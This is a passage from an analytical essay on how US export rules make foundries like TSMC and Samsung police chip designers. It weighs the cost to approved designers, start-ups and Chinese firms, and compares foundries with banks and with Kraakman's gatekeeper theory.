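The largest designers have some protection beyond the foundry's promises. TSMC's two biggest customers bring in more than a third of its revenue, so betraying either would be ruinously expensive. A start-up has no such leverage and depends on TSMC's fear for its reputation, which protects the start-up only if other customers would hear about a leak. Chinese designers have instead relied on a foundry outside China to keep serving them during disputes between governments.

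So the first premise is broadly true, although Nvidia would probably stay with TSMC for its technology even if it trusted the company somewhat less.

### What policing takes away

An approved designer loses very little, because the foundry can accept its datasheet and doesn't report its orders. Nvidia or Apple might still feel uneasy about a foundry used to answering Washington's questions, but both already deal with the same export regulations when they sell their own products. They may even gain from the policing of others, since a suspended order frees factory space.

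A start-up with authorized status gives up more, because BIS learns its product names and quantities every quarter. The start-up might reasonably reply that it was hiding these from competitors and doesn't mind the US government knowing them. Delay may worry it more than disclosure. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal 2026) cites a November report in Nikkei Asia that TSMC had put some non-Chinese developers' shipments on hold, along with Chinese ones, while it reviewed compliance. This account is second-hand and doesn't name the companies, which might have been based in Singapore or Malaysia, or had Chinese investors. But if TSMC held their shipments only because it needed time to check, honest designers were delayed by a rule aimed at others.

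It is also unclear when a start-up with neither status needs a licence. Lee Jin-kyung (2026), in *US Chip Export Rules Burden Samsung and TSMC Too*, describes the November 2026 rule as requiring a licence to export certain advanced chips to any country if their designer is neither approved nor authorized. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* also mentions global licensing requirements. That is broader than the presumption alone, under which the need for a licence depends on the chip's destination and recipient. If these accounts are right, a start-up that let its authorized status lapse and couldn't pass a transistor count might need a licence even to ship to Japan.

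Chinese designers have lost the most, but TSMC has not shut them out completely. *Overseas Foundries Are Restricted, So Who Will Take Chinese Chip Orders?* (Zheng, 2026), an Economic Observer report, explains that a designer can still ask BIS to classify a chip in advance, and that a foundry can keep making the chip if BIS decides it is not controlled. ASR Microelectronics, which designs wireless chips, told investors on 19 November that TSMC had not stopped making its chips at 12 nanometres or below, and that properly classified chips could still be made. Four days later SigmaStar, which designs chips for surveillance cameras, said that all its advanced chips had BIS classifications.

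TSMC still makes advanced chips for some Chinese designers, provided they have US authorization. To get it, a designer must tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about its chip, so it gives up some secrecy towards the US government to keep using TSMC.

It is fair to say, in judging TSMC's character, that the US government broke the promise here and TSMC merely obeyed. But a customer needs its supplier to be dependable as well as honest. A Chinese designer can believe that TSMC would never leak its files and still plan for the day when TSMC stops filling its orders.

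### Signs that designers mind

Few companies publicly objected to the 2025 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security received 15 comments on it, while TSMC alone has more than 500 customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association's comment did not mention confidentiality.

For approved designers, this silence probably does mean that they have no complaint. They have lawyers and lobbyists, and they complain readily about other export rules. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, for example, Nvidia warned investors that export controls could lead customers outside China to avoid American chips because of the burden of compliance. That warning was about Nvidia's own sales and implied no distrust of TSMC.

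A start-up's silence is harder to interpret. The start-up may have nobody who reads the Federal Register. Objecting would also mean criticising the agency that decides on its application for approval, and drawing attention to itself at a foundry that has more customers than it can serve. Its managers may strongly dislike the quarterly report but keep quiet, or they may regard it as routine paperwork.

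Chinese designers and their investors do mind. Zheng reports that shares in the AI chip designer Enflame fell 20% on the day the November rule took effect. Its competitor MetaX fell nearly 15%, and Moore Threads more than 8%. The next day, Enflame and another designer, Iluvatar CoreX, announced that business was normal and that they were working with Chinese suppliers. On 25 November Iluvatar's shares fell another 18.5% and Biren's almost 25%. These falls show that investors expect trouble with supply, but not whether anyone feels betrayed by TSMC.

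### Leaving a foundry and holding back

Moving a chip to another foundry is slow. Each foundry provides a design kit with the rules and measurements for its own process, and the kits are not interchangeable. A product director at a chip company in Shenzhen told Zheng that a designer has to alter the layout, wait for a trial batch and have its customers test the result, which often takes months. The designer must also pay for new masks.

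Approved designers can afford this, and some do it. In July 2025 Samsung announced a contract worth about $16.5 billion, and Elon Musk said the customer was Tesla, which wanted a future AI chip made at Samsung's new plant in Texas. Musk was pleased that Samsung would let Tesla help improve the production line. Export checks don't seem to have influenced Tesla's choice, and Samsung has the same duties under the US rules as TSMC. Most start-ups cannot pay for two versions of a chip, and the foundries they might move to also police their customers.

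A Chinese AI chip designer's main alternative is SMIC, which *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes as China's only foundry with a 7-nanometre-class process. In July, four months before the new rule, 15 companies were competing for that process, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). By the third quarter SMIC was using 97.3% of its total capacity and had slowed its engineering and research work to fill urgent orders. An analyst told Zheng that Chinese foundries had allocated most of their advanced capacity for the first half of 2027.

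Companies have moved there all the same. Biren says that it has replaced the affected foreign components and services with domestic or in-house ones, and MetaX has largely established production of its C600 series in China. But not every such move shows a loss of trust. Biren needed another manufacturer because TSMC suspended its production in 2022. Better evidence would be a designer that pays for a second version of a chip while TSMC is still willing to make the first. Zheng reports that some Chinese designers have begun to consider such backups. Samsung also remains attractive to designers that can secure production there, which suggests that they would still use a foreign foundry if one accepted them.

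Holding back designs is even less practical than leaving. A foundry needs the whole layout to make the masks, so a designer can't keep the best part to itself. It might instead use a code name for the product, since the quarterly report includes model numbers only if the foundry knows them, send the dies to a separate packaging company, or decline to name its customers. But such ordinary discretion has become riskier for the designers that most need it, because under the vetting form a refusal to answer questions about end users is a warning sign, and a foundry may find a chip harder to clear if it doesn't do the packaging.

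Zheng writes that several makers of car and server chips had instead adjusted their designs to stay below 30 billion transistors. They were adapting to a limit, as a lorry builder adapts to a weight limit on a bridge, and it is hard to call that distrust.

### Why full order books cannot settle the question

TSMC appears to have lost little or no business because of policing. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that demand for advanced processes far exceeded what the company could supply. He also said that customers may not sublet or auction their wafer capacity, which suggests that other companies want to buy it.

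These facts are good evidence that designers need TSMC but weak evidence that they trust it. Suppose moving a chip to another foundry would cost a designer $100 million in redesign and lost sales. The designer also thinks TSMC's reports to BIS expose it to some risk, which it would pay $20 million to avoid. It stays with TSMC, as it would if it would pay nothing or $90 million to avoid the risk. TSMC receives the same order in every case, so an outsider who sees only the order can infer only that the designer would pay less than $100 million to avoid the risk.

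A better place to look for lost trust would be a market where designers can choose between foundries. The 16/14-nanometre generation comes closest, because the presumption applies there and several foundries outside China offer similar processes. But those foundries must all comply with the same rule. A designer that left TSMC for GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, would have to go through the same checks again, so it would probably be leaving over price or service. To find out how much policing weakens trust, one would have to ask designers privately or observe what they pay for and what contract terms they demand. For example, they might insist that the foundry tell them exactly what it reports, or pay more to a foundry that keeps its compliance staff separate from its sales staff. No survey of this kind seems to have been published.

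### The claim that buyers "design out" US technology

The semiconductor industry argues more broadly that export controls drive customers away from American technology altogether. In its 2025 comments on the foundry rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote that recent controls were causing many customers worldwide to rely more on non-US chip suppliers. It asked the Commerce Department to study how much foreign competitors were replacing US technology that buyers had "designed out" of their products.

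The association gave no figures for this shift, and its request for a study suggests it had no good ones. It made similar warnings about other rules. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the association expected limits on computing power for many countries to push buyers towards foreign alternatives, even inferior ones. In October 2025 SIA (2025) told BIS that the agency's rule on companies half-owned by listed ones could hold back legitimate trade and make American firms less competitive. About 70% of the US industry's revenue comes from overseas customers, which makes the association's worry understandable but also gives it a reason to make the worry sound urgent.

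Evidence from China supports part of the claim. SMIC's quarterly revenue first reached $3 billion in the spring of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier, and its profit nearly tripled. Alibaba's chief executive said in November that the company was training its next generation of AI models on chips designed by its own subsidiary. Yet much of this would have happened anyway, because China's government wants a domestic chip industry. SMIC also says that demand has grown quickly for simpler products, such as power-management chips. And Chinese buyers are replacing chips they can't reliably get, whereas "designing out" usually means that a customer could buy an American product and decides not to.

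There is much less evidence outside China. The claim also applies poorly to foundries, because a designer that wanted to avoid US jurisdiction would need an advanced factory without American machines, software or technology, and none is available to it. The association's point about packaging is more convincing. It warned that if foreign subsidiaries of American packaging companies could not get approved status, foreign competitors would take their business. Designers can choose among many packaging companies, so a small difference in legal status could well decide who gets an order.

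### The same duty for every foundry

Even if policing makes designers trust foundries less, it may not make them trust TSMC less than Samsung or Intel. This is a strong reply to the worry that TSMC would lose market share. In the example above, the designer might put the risk from reporting at $150 million, more than the $100 million cost of moving, and still stay because it would face the same risk at Samsung.

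The reply depends on the foundries applying the rule the same way. Samsung and TSMC both suspended shipments in November, which suggests that neither was trying to win customers by ignoring it. But a person close to Chinese AI chip companies told Zheng that TSMC's compliance checks are stricter, and that some designers were still trying to get a share of Samsung's limited capacity. One anonymous source is thin evidence, but if the claim is true, the stricter foundry loses some orders to the other. TSMC can easily bear that loss while its factories are full. Samsung, which has had trouble filling its own, has more reason to give a customer the benefit of the doubt.

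SMIC is the real exception, because it is on the Entity List itself and has no reason to help BIS keep chips from Chinese designers. A year ago, Chinese companies could weigh TSMC's better technology against SMIC's greater political safety, but US rules now prevent many of them from choosing TSMC. SMIC is also taking advantage of its position. James reports that it raised prices and told customers to expect "fairer pricing".

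This does not make SMIC neutral. A supply-chain source told Zheng that Huawei would account for the largest share of Chinese AI chips delivered in 2027, followed by Alibaba. A small designer at SMIC has to compete for wafers with Huawei, which sells rival chips and matters far more to the Chinese government. SMIC's advantage also hardly extends beyond China. A start-up in Munich that dislikes sending its order quantities to Washington is unlikely to prefer sending its whole design to a partly state-owned foundry in Shanghai. SMIC would also make its chips on an older process.

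The common duty doesn't resolve the concern about secrecy, because TSMC's customers can be worse off even if its competitive position is safe. If every foundry reports to BIS, all designers in allied countries who lack approved status have less privacy than they had in 2024, and no foundry has an incentive to offer them more.

### Whether policing protects honest customers

Supporters of the rule can also argue that it makes TSMC more trustworthy to everyone else. A serious violation by one dishonest designer could interrupt TSMC's supply of machines and spare parts, which would hurt all its customers. TSMC warned in its 2024 annual report that delays or refusals of export licences could make key equipment unavailable and prevent it from expanding its factories on time. On this view, filling in a form is a small burden that helps protect designers from such disruption.

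The argument is reasonable, but the worst case is unlikely. Officials and TSMC both know that if the US government cut off TSMC's machines, it would also cut off Nvidia, Apple and a large part of the American defence industry. A fine is much more likely, and TSMC could easily afford it. Customers would be more exposed to smaller measures, such as a slow licence for one plant or a sudden order to stop a type of shipment. The Commerce Department's letter to TSMC in November 2024 was one such measure, and better checks on Sophgo might have avoided it.

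This protection is somewhat circular, since the US government both creates the danger and offers the protection against it. The protection still has value. A customer may dislike the export controls and still be glad that other customers obey them, if the alternative is that the government disrupts the foundry's work for everyone. But the benefits and burdens fall on different people. An approved designer gets the protection with almost no extra work. A start-up has to complete paperwork and may have a shipment delayed. An honest Chinese designer of car chips bears the greatest burden and gets little protection, because TSMC may be unable to make the designer's chips even if the designer follows every rule.

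### Banks and the customers they drop

Banks have done similar work for much longer. Anti-money-laundering laws require them to identify their customers and the owners of corporate customers, watch for unusual payments, and report suspicions to the authorities. In the United States, a bank may not tell a customer that it has filed such a report. Most people know that banks check them and still keep their money there, which suggests that a business that depends on confidentiality can survive a duty to report its clients.

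The harm has mostly fallen on customers that banks no longer wanted. Regulators call it de-risking when a bank drops or avoids a whole category of clients rather than judge each one. In a 2015 World Bank survey, three-quarters of large international banks reported a decline in correspondent accounts, which smaller banks hold with them to make payments abroad. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office estimated that about 80% of banks near the US border with Mexico had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered a high money-laundering risk, because such customers attracted closer attention from regulators.

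Banks drop customers partly because they fear penalties, but the US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking concluded that profitability was the main factor. A bank may spend more on checking a money-transfer business that sends small sums to Somalia than it earns in fees from that customer. A similar customer for a foundry would be a twenty-person start-up that wants a few dozen wafers and has a complicated list of investors.

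The National Foreign Trade Council, a US business group, complained that BIS's now-suspended rule on companies half-owned by listed ones applied strict liability to ownership checks and left companies with "virtually no room for error" (NFTC, 2025). A foundry that must identify a designer's ultimate parent has a similar reason to fear penalties. It can reduce the chance of a mistake by asking customers for more information or by avoiding those whose ownership raises questions.

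The comparison with banks fails in several ways, most of which put designers in a worse position than bank customers. A person rejected by one bank can usually try others, although the search may be long and humiliating, whereas a designer that needs TSMC's newest process has very few alternatives. A bank also sees the payments it is supposed to judge, but a foundry seldom sees how a chip is used. Finally, a customer's bank balance is private, but the bank couldn't build a product from it. A foundry receives the design file, which is the designer's main asset and is valuable largely because competitors don't have it.

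The bank rules also differ politically from the chip export controls. They follow standards set by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body whose members include both the United States and China, so a bank that checks its customers is enforcing something close to a shared law against crime. A Chinese designer has a reason for resentment that the ordinary bank customer lacks, because a foundry that checks for Chinese ownership is enforcing one country's policy against another.

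### Foundries as gatekeepers

Legal scholars have a theory of when it makes sense to conscript a private business in this way. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) asks when the law should impose liability on people who could prevent misconduct but neither commit it nor chiefly profit from it. Its examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who might hire illegal immigrants. A gatekeeper prevents the wrong by refusing to cooperate. For example, a fraudulent company cannot sell its shares without the accountant's signature.

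Kraakman thought that gatekeeper liability works under four conditions. The first two are that ordinary penalties cannot deter the wrongdoers themselves and that the gatekeeper lacks sufficient reasons of its own to stop them. The other two are that the gatekeeper can reliably prevent the misconduct, whatever other options the wrongdoers have, and that legal rules can make it detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

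Foundries easily meet the condition about penalties, because BIS can do little to punish a front company that exists only on paper, or Huawei, which is already on the Entity List. Foundries probably meet the condition about incentives too. TSMC profited from Sophgo's orders, and before the scandal it had no strong commercial reason to ask what the chips were for.

Foundries are better placed than most gatekeepers to prevent violations. A dishonest company turned away by one accountant can look for a more obliging one, but a customer that needs a 3-nanometre chip has no more obliging alternative to TSMC. TSMC has less power to prevent violations at 7 nanometres, because SMIC also makes those chips, but SMIC has no spare capacity, so a refusal by TSMC is still effective for now. If SMIC adds enough production, TSMC will lose a customer when it refuses a Chinese designer, and the chip will still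 be made.

The theory gives most cause for doubt about detection, because counting transistors is easy but unreliable, and reading the design sacrifices too much secrecy. Tracing a company's owners may cost more than a small order is worth. The November rule lowers the cost by letting the foundry decide without examining the chip, at least when the designer is openly Chinese. But Kraakman's condition concerns the cost of detecting misconduct, and a foundry detects none when it refuses a simple television chip because of where its designer is headquartered. The rule now stops many chips that involve no misconduct.

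The theory also helps to explain why foundries may refuse too many customers, since an honest customer who is turned away bears most of the loss. In a competitive market, a gatekeeper would be more reluctant to refuse customers because it would lose their fees, but TSMC can sell the same wafers to someone else by the end of the week.

Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* extends the idea from accountants and lawyers to large companies that regulators require to supervise other businesses. These companies write inspection rights into their contracts and must pressure or punish businesses that break the rules. Van Loo sees real advantages for regulators with few staff, and BIS collects reports from a handful of foundries for much the same reason. He also warns that a badly designed system gives private firms a great deal of unaccountable authority. A designer can reapply if BIS rejects its application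 for approved status, but a start-up with a Chinese investor has nobody to appeal to if TSMC turns it away. TSMC does not have to explain whether the problem was the investor, the paperwork or the size of the order.
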